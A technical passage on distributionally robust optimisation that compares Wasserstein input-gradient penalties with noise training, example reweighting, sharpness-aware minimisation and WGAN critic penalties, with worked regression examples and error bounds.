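García Trillos and García Trillos describe what happens when the gradients are much larger or much smaller than the radius. In the first case, the expansion above applies. In the second, the worst-case rise is about ρ²/2 times an average of the largest eigenvalues of the Hessians, counting negative ones as zero. At order 2 this average becomes the single largest eigenvalue anywhere in the data, because the adversary can use its whole budget on the most curved input. In the example this gives 0.04, close to the true 0.0406. They consider an explicit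 formula practically unobtainable when the gradients and radius are of similar size. This middle range could well matter for networks that fit their training data closely, since fitting an example well usually flattens the loss there.

### What is proved about the second-order expansion

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, give an upper bound that adds a curvature term to the same first-order penalty. This term is ρ² times an average of the largest eigenvalue of ½H. The bound holds only for p above 2, so it does not cover the order-2 ball. It is also loose whenever the gradient points away from the most curved direction, because the adversary cannot move in both directions at once. As p falls towards 2, the average gives more weight to the most curved inputs, and in the limit it depends only on the largest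 eigenvalue in the data.

*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) replaces the upper bound with an exact expansion up to o(ρ²). At order 2 and for an ordinary expected loss, the formula is the one derived above. The theorem also covers quantities that depend on the data distribution in more complicated ways than an average does. Sauldubois states it for one-dimensional data and notes that it extends to more dimensions.

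Besides smoothness and limits on growth, the theorem has three main assumptions. The data distribution has no atoms, so no single point has positive probability. The loss is strongly concave on the data, so it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The size of the gradient stays above some positive constant.

A training set violates the condition on atoms because each of its n examples has probability 1/n. Neural losses are not concave in the input, and their gradients can come arbitrarily close to zero. Strong concavity also forces κ to be negative for an expected loss, so the theorem covers only cases in which the gradient penalty overstates the worst case. For a safety guarantee, the concern is that the penalty understates it.

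Sauldubois's numerical test uses a neural network to search for the worst moves and takes the result as the true value. The linear approximation clearly departs from this value once the radius exceeds 0.25. The explicit second-order formula remains a good approximation, and maximising the quadratic expansion numerically is more accurate still. The figure of 0.25 depends on the function and the units of the data, so it is a poor guide to a suitable radius for images. The search also ran much faster when it started from the second-order moves than from a random start, and this finding is more likely to carry over to other problems.

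None of the three assumptions is necessary for a finite training set at order 2. A direct argument needs G to be positive, the loss to be twice continuously differentiable near each training input, and a finite number M such that

ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ≤ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + gᵢᵀδ + (M/2)‖δ‖² for every i and every δ.

A finite smoothness constant L guarantees this with M = L. Two bounds then enclose the worst case:

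- Moving every input by ρgᵢ/G uses exactly the allowed budget, so the loss after these moves is a lower bound.
- Every λ in the dual formula gives an upper bound, including λ = G/(2ρ). As ρ shrinks, this λ grows. Once 2λ exceeds M, a move longer than ‖gᵢ‖/(λ − M/2) costs more than it gains, so only ever shorter moves are worth making and the quadratic expansion becomes accurate for all of them.

Both bounds equal the ordinary loss plus ρG + ρ²κ/2, up to o(ρ²). Atoms cause no difficulty, because the dual formula allows for splitting them. Individual inputs may have zero gradient as long as the average G is positive. This is less clear for p above 2, because Sauldubois's correction to each move divides by the first-order move raised to the power p − 2, and the first-order move is zero wherever the gradient is zero. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so this problem does not arise.

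The direct argument does not establish how small ρ must be. A ReLU classifier with cross-entropy loss satisfies the argument's conditions as long as no training input lies exactly on a kink. But M then depends on the distance to the nearest kink, and it may be so large that the guarantee holds only for radii too small to matter in practice.

### Linear regression, where the exact answer is known

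Squared-loss linear regression has an exact worst case that can check all of these formulas. Let the model predict β·x, with labels fixed, and let eᵢ = yᵢ − β·xᵢ be the residuals and R their root mean square. The best way to raise the loss at input i is to move it parallel to β, in the direction that enlarges the residual. A move of length tᵢ changes the loss from eᵢ² to (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖)². The average loss becomes

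R² + 2‖β‖·mean(|eᵢ|tᵢ) + ‖β‖²·mean(tᵢ²).

With mean(tᵢ²) at most ρ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits mean(|eᵢ|tᵢ) to Rρ, and moves proportional to the residuals reach this limit. Splitting the mass at an input changes nothing in the bound. Hence

constrained worst case = (R + ρ‖β‖)².

Here G = 2R‖β‖, so the gradient penalty is 2ρR‖β‖, the cross term of the square (R + ρ‖β‖)². The curvature along each gradient is 2‖β‖², so the curvature term is ρ²‖β‖², the last term of the square. The second-order expansion is therefore exact at every radius.

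In the penalised form, the worst case is R²λ/(λ − ‖β‖²) when λ > ‖β‖². It is infinite when λ < ‖β‖², and also when λ = ‖β‖² unless every residual is zero. The table uses a single coefficient β = 2 and residuals of ±1, so the ordinary loss is 1, G is 4 and the Hessian is 8.

| Problem | With gradient penalty | With curvature term too | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius ρ = 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
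| Radius ρ = 0.5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Price λ = 40 | 1.100 | 1.110 | 1.111 |
| Price λ = 8 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Price λ = 4 | 2.00 | 3.00 | infinite |

At λ = 8 the gradient penalty predicts that the adversary moves each input by 0.25, but it actually moves each by 0.5, because the loss rises faster the further the input moves. At λ = 4 the transport cost exactly cancels the curvature term, and the remaining linear gain is unbounded. The constrained form stays finite at every radius ρ. As ρ grows, the matching λ falls towards 4 but never reaches it. At ρ = 0.1 the matching λ is 24, of which the first-order rule G/(2ρ) gives 20 and the correction C/(2G²) adds the remaining 4.

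Blanchet, Kang and Murthy proved the constrained formula and linked it to the square-root lasso, an established form of regression that sets some coefficients exactly to zero. Minimising (R + ρ‖β‖)² is the same as minimising R + ρ‖β‖. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, ‖β‖ becomes the dual norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the problem is the square-root lasso.

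Bartl and colleagues use the formula to approximate how robustness shifts the coefficients. Suppose the ordinary least-squares solution in the example is β = 2 and the inputs have mean square 1. For ρ = 0.1, their approximation gives a robust coefficient of 1.9, and the exact value is 1.8995. They also found that the approximate and exact shifts matched closely in a simulation with ten inputs and 2,000 observations.

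Refitting lowers the worst-case loss only slightly, from 1.440 at β = 2 to 1.428 at the robust coefficient. A theorem by Bartl and colleagues explains this by showing that, to first order in the radius, refitting does not lower the worst-case loss, except through the choice among equally good ordinary solutions. For small radii, the benefit of robust training is therefore of order ρ², the same order as the curvature term. When the ordinary solution is unique and the training loss curves upwards around it, the gradient penalty alone still determines the leading shift in the weights, and the curvature term changes them only at order ρ².

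When many solutions fit the data perfectly, as in regression with more coefficients than observations, the gradient penalty cannot distinguish between them, because they all have R = 0 and therefore G = 0. The exact worst-case loss is ρ²‖β‖², which is lowest for the solution with the smallest ‖β‖, so the solutions differ only in the curvature term. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that when the inputs are linearly independent, the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm minimises the worst-case loss for every radius below a computable threshold. Curvature may matter in a similar way for large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, although their loss is not quadratic and the analogy is loose.

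Stefansson and colleagues also extend the exact formula to every order p from 2 to ∞. The worst case is the largest average of (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖)² when the p-th root of the mean p-th power of the moves tᵢ is at most ρ. When the residuals are equal, the order makes no difference, so the table's 1.44 holds for every p. With residuals of 0.2 and 1.4, whose root mean square is still 1, the worst case falls from 1.44 at p = 2 to 1.36 at p = ∞, because no move can then exceed ρ, even for the larger residual.

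Below p = 2 the worst case is infinite for any non-zero β, because the squared loss grows faster than the transport cost. At p = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move a millionth of the data by 100,000. With β = 2 this raises the average loss by about 40,000, and moving a smaller fraction of the data farther raises it more. The first-order formula for p = 1 gives 1.40.

For the orders where the problem makes sense, Stefansson and colleagues show that a suitable radius doesn't depend on the noise level. It must exceed a ratio with the noise in both numerator and denominator, so doubling the noise leaves the ratio unchanged. With a radius shrinking roughly like 1/√n, they bound the mean squared error of the fitted values at the training inputs by a multiple of 1/√n. The bound improves to a multiple of 1/n if few true coefficients are non-zero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated.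 Simulations at p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ followed the predicted rates. The choice among these orders therefore seems to matter little for accuracy in linear regression, although it changes the worst case being guarded against.

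## Similar penalties that come from other perturbations

Several other training methods add a penalty built from gradients, slopes or second derivatives, and the names often overlap. The methods differ in what they perturb and in whether they take the worst case or the average over perturbations. They are easy to compare on the regression example tabulated in the previous section, which has β = 2, residuals of ±1, an ordinary loss of 1 and an order-2 worst case of 1.44 at ρ = 0.1. Here the two training examples both have input 1, and their labels are 1 and 3.

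### Random input noise

Trainers often add fresh Gaussian noise to each input every time the network sees it. Suppose each coordinate of the noise ξ has mean zero and variance σ², independently of the others. In a quadratic expansion of the loss, the linear term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to point down the slope as up it. Products of different coordinates also average to zero, which leaves only the squares:

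E[ℓ(θ; x + ξ, y)] ≈ ℓ(θ; x, y) + (σ²/2) tr H,

where tr H, the trace of the input Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues.

Write f(x) for the network's output and take the squared error (f(x) − y)². The rise in loss is then

σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f − y)Δf,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input and Δf is the trace of the output's own Hessian. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, argued that only the first term matters for training. (Bishop's formula has an extra factor of ½ on the second term, which Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, repeat. Direct expansion gives the version above.)

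Bishop starts from the fact that a sufficiently flexible network minimises squared error by predicting the average label at each input. Small noise moves the best prediction away from that average by an amount of order σ². At the minimum, f − y therefore averages to order σ² at each input, even though individual residuals can be large, and the second term is of order σ⁴. Dropping the second term also helps in practice because it has no lower bound, so minimising the full expansion directly could drive the objective down indefinitely.

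Bishop concludes that noise training and the penalty σ²‖∇f‖² give the same network when σ is small. This is too strong, because the second term can be zero at a minimum and still have a slope there that shifts the minimum. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, point out that noise training in effect replaces the target function by its convolution with the noise density. For inputs spread evenly along a line with labels x², noise training gives x² + σ². Minimising the squared error plus σ²‖∇f‖² gives x² + 2σ² away from the ends of the data, so the penalty smooths twice as much. For a linear model the second term is zero, so noise training is ridge regression with penalty σ²‖β‖².

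The noise penalty contains the gradient of the output, ∇f, whereas the Wasserstein penalty contains the gradient of the loss, g. For squared error, g = 2(f − y)∇f, which is zero when the network fits the data perfectly. The Wasserstein penalty ρG is therefore zero for every perfect fit, while the noise penalty still favours those with a less steep output.

For classification the two penalties can coincide. If f is the predicted probability of class 1, a logistic function of a score a, then Bishop's analysis of the cross-entropy loss gives a noise penalty of (σ²/2) f(1 − f)‖∇a‖², while the squared input-gradient norm is (f − y)²‖∇a‖². When the predicted probabilities match the actual label frequencies, (f − y)² averages f(1 − f), and the noise penalty becomes (σ²/2)G², which is the squared gradient penalty with σ² = 1/(2λ). On training data, however, networks are often more confident than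 that. For an example with the correct label and f = 0.99, the factor f(1 − f) in the noise penalty is 0.0099, while the factor (f − y)² in the Wasserstein penalty is 0.0001.

Noise training never computes the penalty explicitly, but Reed and colleagues note that it needs many more presentations of each example to average over the noise. The penalty also depends on the direction of the noise. Jacobsen and colleagues start from the common hypothesis that high-dimensional data lie near a lower-dimensional surface, in which case ordinary Gaussian noise points almost entirely away from the surface. Projecting the noise onto the surface's tangent directions leaves only the tangential part of ∇f in the penalty. In their experiments on known surfaces in three dimensions, noise adapted to the surface's geometry improved generalisation on highly curved surfaces, and on simpler ones it did no worse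 than training without noise.

### How far noise falls below the worst case

Adding noise to the training inputs is one of the moves available to the Wasserstein adversary. With d input coordinates, the mean squared length of the noise is dσ², so the noisy data lie within an order-2 ball of radius ρ = σ√d. The expected loss under noise therefore cannot exceed the worst-case loss over that ball. In terms of ρ, the noise raises the loss by about

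(ρ²/2) × (tr H)/d,

which is ρ²/2 times the average eigenvalue of H. The worst case rises by about ρG. Two things separate these quantities. Noise loses the whole linear term, so its effect shrinks like ρ² and not like ρ. It also spreads its length over all d directions, most of which may have little curvature.

In the regression example, noise of root-mean-square length 0.1 raises the loss from 1 to 1.04, compared with 1.44 in the worst case. With 784 inputs, ‖β‖ still 2 and residuals still ±1, the worst-case loss would still be 1.44, but the noise would raise the loss only to 1.00005. Noise √784 = 28 times longer would raise the loss to 1.04 again. This adds the ρ²‖β‖² term in the expansion of (R + ρ‖β‖)², but not the cross term 2ρR‖β‖, which is ten times as large here.

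A similar factor of √d appears in the amount of random noise needed to change a classifier's answer. A random unit vector in d dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction, so a random step must be about √d times as long as the shortest possible step to reach a flat decision boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this up to constants for linear classifiers and extend it to non-linear ones whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. For their ImageNet networks, √d is about 400. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that the classifier in a linear example with 2,500 dimensions withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change.

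Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can choose the worst direction, but only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. In theory, this attacker needs a step √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. They tested this on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m between d/100 and d, and the average ratio was always within 10% of the prediction. Even when m is only d/100, the attacker therefore needs a step only about ten times the minimum. Good accuracy under random noise is thus weak evidence of robustness, even to a heavily restricted attacker.

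*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the gap between ordinary performance and probabilistic robustness vanishes as the dimension grows. Probabilistic robustness requires good performance under all but a small fraction of perturbations. The gap between ordinary and worst-case performance does not vanish.

### Order-1 balls and the Lipschitz constant

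The order-1 bound is the ordinary loss plus ρ times the Lipschitz constant. It holds because moving probability mass raises its loss by at most the Lipschitz constant times the distance moved, and the mean distance is at most ρ.

The bound is exact for convex losses on an unbounded input space, and for this case Kuhn and colleagues construct an adversary that approaches it. The adversary moves a fraction q of the probability mass a distance ρ/q along the steepest direction and leaves the rest in place. As q shrinks, nearly all of the moved mass's path lies where the loss is steepest. Usually no single distribution attains the maximum.

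Suppose a logistic classifier has score 2x and one training example at x = 5 with the correct label. The input gradient of the loss there has magnitude about 0.00009, so at ρ = 0.1 the gradient estimate of the rise in loss is about 0.000009. The Lipschitz constant of the loss is 2, so the true order-1 rise is 0.2. Moving just a thousandth of the mass by 100 raises the expected loss by 0.19. The order-1 penalty does not depend on the data, so it would be the same if the example were at x = 50.

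For linear models, this penalty reduces to a familiar penalty on the size of the weights. Gao and colleagues prove that if the loss depends on the input only through β·x and its slope approaches its maximum far from the data, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus ρL₁‖β‖_*, even when the loss is not convex. Here L₁ is the largest slope of the loss as a function of β·x, and ‖β‖_* is the dual norm of β. For the hinge and logistic losses, L₁ = 1, so the penalty is ρ‖β‖_*. In regression, the adversary may also be allowed to move labels, with a unit of label movement counted the same as a unit of input movement. Then max(‖β‖_*, 1) replaces ‖β‖_*, because moving the label can raise the loss more per unit than moving the input when ‖β‖_* < 1.

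Deep networks are hard to treat exactly because their Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute in general. For networks with one hidden layer, a related problem can be treated exactly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (Pallage and Lesage-Landry, 2024) builds on a result of Pilanci and Ergen that turns training such a ReLU network into a convex problem. The method first lists the patterns in which the hidden units can switch on and off across the training set, or samples some of them at random. It then replaces each input x with a longer vector that has copies of x for every pattern that is on and zeros for every pattern that is off. The network is linear in this longer vector, so its absolute error is that of a linear regression. The order-1 worst case is therefore the mean absolute error plus ρ times the dual norm of the coefficients (including a fixed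 coefficient for the label), and a standard solver can find the global minimum.

The guarantee is exact for a ball around the longer vectors, which differs from a ball around the raw inputs. The adversary can change one copy of x and leave another alone, which no change to a real input could do. Conversely, a tiny change to x that switches a pattern on turns a block of zeros into a full copy of x, which can be a large change in the longer vector. A radius in one space therefore has no simple equivalent in the other. The method is also limited to small networks and datasets. Pallage and Lesage-Landry used fewer than 300 neurons and 3,000 samples, in applications such as forecasting the hourly energy use of buildings in Montréal. The method suits small regression problems where a global optimum is valuable, but its use for deep image classifiers remains an open question.

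### Reweighting the existing examples

A φ-divergence measures how much one distribution's probabilities differ from another's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the best-known example. In the φ-divergence balls considered here, the adversary can only change the weights of the training examples.

The Pearson χ² divergence gives the simplest derivation. Let the new weight of example i be (1 + uᵢ)/n. The weights must still sum to 1, so the uᵢ average zero, and the ball requires their mean square to be at most r. The average loss rises by the mean of uᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

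√r × S,

where S is the standard deviation of the losses over the training set. The adversary reaches the bound by making each uᵢ proportional to how far ℓᵢ lies above the average, provided that no weight becomes negative.

If four examples have losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the mean is 0.3 and S is about 0.346. At r = 0.01, the adversary raises the weight of the last example from 0.25 to about 0.293 and lowers each of the others to about 0.236. The average loss rises to 0.335, which matches the formula.

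This calculation has the same structure as the one for the Wasserstein ball. If we subtract λ times the mean of uᵢ² from the adversary's objective instead of fixing a budget, the penalty is S²/(4λ). With a fixed budget, the penalty is proportional to S. Researchers call both versions variance regularisation, although the fixed-budget version penalises the standard deviation. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the penalty's leading term is √r × S for every sufficiently smooth φ-divergence, provided the divergence is scaled to match χ² near equal weights. With its usual scaling, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives √(2r) × S.

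A variance penalty can make a convex problem NP-hard, whereas minimizing the exact worst-case loss keeps the problem convex. The exact worst-case loss that a gradient penalty approximates also preserves convexity.

S and G measure unrelated things. In the regression example, both training losses equal 1, so S = 0 and no reweighting can raise the average loss at any radius. But G = 4, and moving the inputs by 0.1 raises the loss to 1.44. More generally, if a network has the same loss on every training example, a φ-divergence adversary cannot raise the average, even when small input changes would. This adversary is better suited to the risk that the deployed system will meet more of the cases it already handles badly.

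### Perturbing the weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation applies the worst-case idea to the network's parameters. With L̄(θ) for the average training loss, it minimises the largest value of L̄(θ + v) over all changes v of length at most ρ. To first order,

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L̄(θ + v) ≈ L̄(θ) + ρ‖∇L̄(θ)‖,

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. In practice the trainer takes one step of length ρ up this gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The aim is to find flat regions of the training loss, in the hope that they generalise better.

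The algebra is the same as for inputs, but the penalty behaves differently because a single weight change v applies to the whole training set. Per-example gradients can therefore cancel before the norm is taken, whereas G averages squared norms, which cannot cancel. In the regression example, the weight gradients of the two examples are 2 and −2. They sum to zero, as they must at any minimum of the ordinary loss, so the first-order penalty is zero. A weight change of 0.1 still raises the loss to 1.01 because of curvature. The input gradients are 4 and −4, which do not cancel in G, so ρG is 0.4.

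The penalty from weight perturbations also depends on how the network is parameterized. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so the input gradients stay the same. But this rescaling changes the weight gradients and therefore the sharpness penalty.

Other methods penalise weight gradients directly. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) analyses a penalty on the mean squared derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights, and calls it both "Jacobian penalization" and "gradient penalty". These names are also used for penalties on input derivatives, so a reader has to check which derivative is meant.

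### The gradient penalty in generative adversarial networks

The phrase "Wasserstein gradient penalty" most often refers to something else again. A Wasserstein generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce realistic data, and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the order-1 Wasserstein distance between real and generated data. The estimate relies on a duality formula:

W₁(P, Q) = max over functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1 of E_P[f] − E_Q[f].

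The critic plays the part of f, so its slope must not exceed 1. A common way to encourage this is to add the penalty

c × E[(‖∇f(x̃)‖ − 1)²],

where c sets the strength and x̃ is a random point on a line between a real and a generated example. The target is 1 because the best critic has slope 1 along the paths of the optimal transport plan. If the critic's gradient norm is 0.5, this penalty makes it steeper, while a penalty on the squared norm would make it flatter.

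The critic in a Wasserstein GAN estimates the Wasserstein distance, whereas robust training uses that distance to limit how far an adversary may move the data. The critic's penalty also uses the gradient of the critic's output, not of a loss on labelled examples, and evaluates it between data points. Gao and colleagues connect the two ideas by using their robust formulation to regularise the training of Wasserstein GANs.

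The table lists the leading penalty for each method. Its last column gives the exact loss in the regression example, where the ordinary loss is 1.

| Method | What changes | Case | Leading penalty | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-2 ball, radius ρ | Inputs | Worst | ρG | 1.44 at ρ = 0.1 |
| Order 2, price λ | Inputs | Worst | G²/(4λ) | 1.11 at λ = 40 |
| Gaussian noise | Inputs | Average | (σ²/2) × mean of tr H | 1.04 at σ = 0.1 |
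| Order-1 ball | Inputs | Worst | ρ × Lipschitz constant (upper bound) | Infinite for squared loss |
| χ² ball, size r | Weights of the examples | Worst | √r × S | 1.00 at every r |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Network weights | Worst | ρ‖∇L̄(θ)‖ | 1.01 at ρ = 0.1 |
| Critic's gradient penalty | Nothing | Neither | c × E[(‖∇f‖ − 1)²] | Not applicable |

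## Conditions under which the approximation is proved

The worst-case loss over an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is the ordinary loss plus the input-gradient penalty ρG plus an error. Some theorems show only that the error becomes negligible relative to ρG as ρ shrinks. Others bound the error at any radius, but the bound contains the smoothness constant L, which is infinite for many networks.

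### The three premises of the limit theorem

Kuhn and colleagues state the limit theorem for every order p > 1 and any norm. With q = p/(p − 1) and inputs from a convex set,

constrained worst case = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ × ( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖_*^q )^(1/q) + o(ρ),

under three conditions:

- Growth: for some constants C and d₀, moving any input a distance d > d₀ raises the loss by at most C·dᵖ.
- Smoothness: the loss has a finite smoothness constant L.
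- Integrability: the averages of ‖g‖_*^q and ‖g‖_*^(2q−2) are finite.

The growth condition stops the adversary from raising the average loss without limit by moving a small amount of probability mass very far. Suppose the loss is |x|³ and the only training input is 0. With p = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move a fraction 0.01/D² of the mass a distance D, which adds 0.01D to the average loss. D has no upper limit, so the worst-case average loss is infinite, as it is for every positive radius ρ. A bounded input domain prevents this. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart in Euclidean distance, and any continuous loss satisfies the growth condition.

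At order 2 the growth condition is redundant, because a loss with finite L cannot grow faster than quadratically. As written, it is also too strict. On an unbounded domain, applying it repeatedly over steps slightly longer than d₀ shows that the loss can grow at most linearly over long distances. This excludes squared loss, even though the second-order expansion is exact for it. The finite-radius bounds below need only smoothness.

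The theorem can fail when inputs are bounded, because its proof assumes that the adversary can always move in the steepest direction, which is false at the edge of the domain. Suppose the loss equals x, inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and every training input is 1. The adversary cannot raise the loss, but the formula gives an increase of ρ. This problem matters for images, since most pixels of an MNIST digit are exactly 0. Gao and colleagues avoid it by letting inputs range over the whole space. On a bounded domain, the formula still gives an upper bound to first order. With Euclidean distance, zeroing every gradient entry that points out of the allowed range gives the correct first-order term.

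Integrability is automatic for a finite training set. It matters only when the ball surrounds a whole population, and even there a smooth, non-negative loss with a finite average satisfies it at order 2. A step of −g/L from any input lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L), and the loss cannot fall below zero, so ‖g‖² ≤ 2Lℓ. Averaging gives

G² ≤ 2L × (average loss).

### Error bounds at a fixed radius

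A finite smoothness constant limits how far the loss can depart from its linear expansion:

|ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) − ℓ(θ; x, y) − g·δ| ≤ (L/2)‖δ‖².

For any transport plan within the budget, the average of the linear part is at most ρG, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the average of the quadratic part is at most Lρ²/2. The order-2 worst-case loss therefore exceeds the ordinary loss by at most ρG + Lρ²/2 at every radius. Kuhn and colleagues prove this bound as one case of a result for all whole-number orders. At order 3, the coefficient of ρ²/2 is an average of Hessian norms at the training inputs instead of the global constant L, and a term in ρ³ accounts for points away from those inputs.

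The moves ρgᵢ/G give a matching lower bound of ρG − Lρ²/2, if the moved points stay in the domain. The gradient penalty is therefore off by at most Lρ²/2 in either direction. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) proves the same two-sided bound with Lρ² in place of Lρ²/2.

In the penalised form, the adversary's gain at one input lies between the maxima of

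g·δ − (λ + L/2)‖δ‖² and g·δ − (λ − L/2)‖δ‖².

The second maximum is finite for every g only if 2λ > L. Completing the square in both gives

‖g‖²/(4λ + 2L) ≤ gain ≤ ‖g‖²/(4λ − 2L).

Averaging over the training set replaces ‖g‖² with G². Dividing the resulting bounds by the squared gradient penalty G²/(4λ) gives 1/(1 + L/(2λ)) and 1/(1 − L/(2λ)), so the accuracy of the penalty depends only on the ratio L/(2λ).

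| L/(2λ) | Smallest possible true rise ÷ penalty | Largest possible true rise ÷ penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.111 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 1.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 2.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 10.0 |

When L/(2λ) = 0.1, the true rise is between about 9% below and 11% above the penalty. In the regression example with β = 2 and residuals of ±1, L = 8. At λ = 40, the penalty is 0.100 and the true rise is 0.111, which is the upper limit.

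Substituting the first-order match λ = G/(2ρ) into L/(2λ) gives Lρ/G, so the approximation is reliable in both forms when Lρ is small compared with G. In the constrained form, the relative error is at most Lρ/(2G), so it stays within 10% when Lρ ≤ 0.2G. Rescaling the loss or the inputs does not change Lρ/G.

The rule is sufficient for an accurate penalty but not necessary, because L measures the largest curvature anywhere in the input space, in any direction, while the leading error depends only on the curvature κ along the gradients at the training inputs. The penalty can still be accurate for a network that violates the rule, but the bound does not guarantee it.

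The order p affects the error as well. In the proof by Kuhn and colleagues, the error shrinks like ρ² for p ≥ 2 but only like ρᵖ for p between 1 and 2. At p = 1.1, halving the radius halves the penalty and divides the error bound by only 2.14. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, give each input its own smoothness constant Lᵢ, which bounds how fast the gradient can change as one moves away from that input. For p > 2 their error bound is

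ρ² × ( mean of Lᵢ^(p/(p−2)) )^((p−2)/p).

At p = 4 the bound is ρ² times the root mean square of the Lᵢ, and as p grows it tends to ρ² times their mean. At p = 2 it is ρ² times the largest Lᵢ, so a single input with a very large Lᵢ can make the bound large for the whole training set.

### Gradients that jump

Gao and colleagues prove the limit theorem under a weaker smoothness condition. The gradient may change between inputs x and x′ by up to h‖x − x′‖^κ̃, where the exponent κ̃ is between 0 and 1 and the factor h may vary between inputs. For orders p ≥ 1 + κ̃, the error is then of order ρ^(1+κ̃). This rate can be exact. For example, the gradient of the loss |x|^1.5 satisfies the condition with κ̃ = 0.5. If the only training input is 0, the training loss and the penalty are both zero and the order-2 worst-case loss is ρ^1.5, so the error is also ρ^1.5. A gradient that jumps corresponds to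 κ̃ = 0, where the error is of order ρ, the same order as the penalty.

The input gradient of a ReLU network can jump, and the accuracy of the approximation depends on how far these jumps are from the training data. Suppose the loss is flat around a training input and starts to rise with slope s at a distance t. The gradient penalty is zero there. If ρ ≤ 2t, the order-2 adversary does best by moving part of the mass a distance 2t, which raises the average loss by sρ²/(4t). This increase is of order ρ², so the limit theorem still holds for this input, but the coefficient s/(4t) grows without limit as t shrinks. With s = 1, t = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves all of the mass by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.099, while the gradient penalty is still zero.

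Many small kinks scattered around many inputs do less damage. Take the penalised form in one dimension, with slope g at the input and a kink ahead of it that increases the slope by s. The adversary gains from the kink only if it lies within t* = (2g + s)/(4λ), and the extra gain is then s(t* − t). If such kinks lie at random distances, with probability c per unit of distance, the average extra gain is

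cs(2g + s)²/(32λ²).

For small s this is csg²/(8λ²), the curvature term for a smooth loss with second derivative cs. Scattered kinks thus act like ordinary curvature, and their effect shrinks in proportion to 1/λ², or to ρ² at the matching radius. A large ReLU network with many inputs near its kinks is probably closer to this case than to the single kink at 0.001, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this for any particular network.

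Liu and colleagues show that, even without any smoothness, the order-2 penalised worst case exceeds the ordinary loss by at most (Lipschitz constant)²/(4λ). This bound is the squared gradient penalty with G replaced by the steepest slope anywhere. The bound applies to ReLU networks, but for a confident classifier the steepest slope can be thousands of times larger than G.

### Bounds that hold for every set of weights

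Because the weights found by training depend on ρ, a theorem about one fixed network is not enough to justify the approximation during training. García Trillos and García Trillos prove a version that is uniform over the weights. They model a residual network, in which each layer adds a small change to its input, as a differential equation whose time variable is depth. The layers and the loss must be twice differentiable, with bounds on their second derivatives that hold for all admissible weights, and the data must lie in a bounded region. For p from 2 to ∞, the error of the gradient penalty is then at most a constant times ρ², with the same constant for all admissible weights.

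The proof requires only a bound B on the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, valid for all inputs and weights, so it does not depend on the residual structure. At order 2, the error is at most Bρ²/2 for all weights, so the weights that minimise the penalised objective have a worst-case loss within Bρ² of the lowest achievable one. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks. Even linear regression satisfies its condition only if the trainer restricts the size of the weights, because the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input has norm 2‖β‖².

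The bound cannot show that training with the penalty is better than ordinary training. By the theorem of Bartl and colleagues, if the ordinary solution is unique and well behaved, its worst-case loss is also within order ρ² of the lowest possible. In the regression example at ρ = 0.1, B = 8, so the bound allows a gap of 0.08, while the ordinary coefficient's worst-case loss is only about 0.012 above the lowest.

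Liu and colleagues study ReLU networks for regression, with a cap K on the product of the layer norms that also caps the network's Lipschitz constant. They compare the worst-case risk of the fitted network with the lowest worst-case risk achievable in either the network class or a class of smooth target functions. Suppose the loss is Lipschitz, the input has d dimensions, the targets have smoothness α ≥ 1, and the radius shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(α+d+1)/(2d+3α)), where n is the number of training samples. Then the expected gap shrinks like n^(−α/(2d+3α)), up to logarithmic factors.

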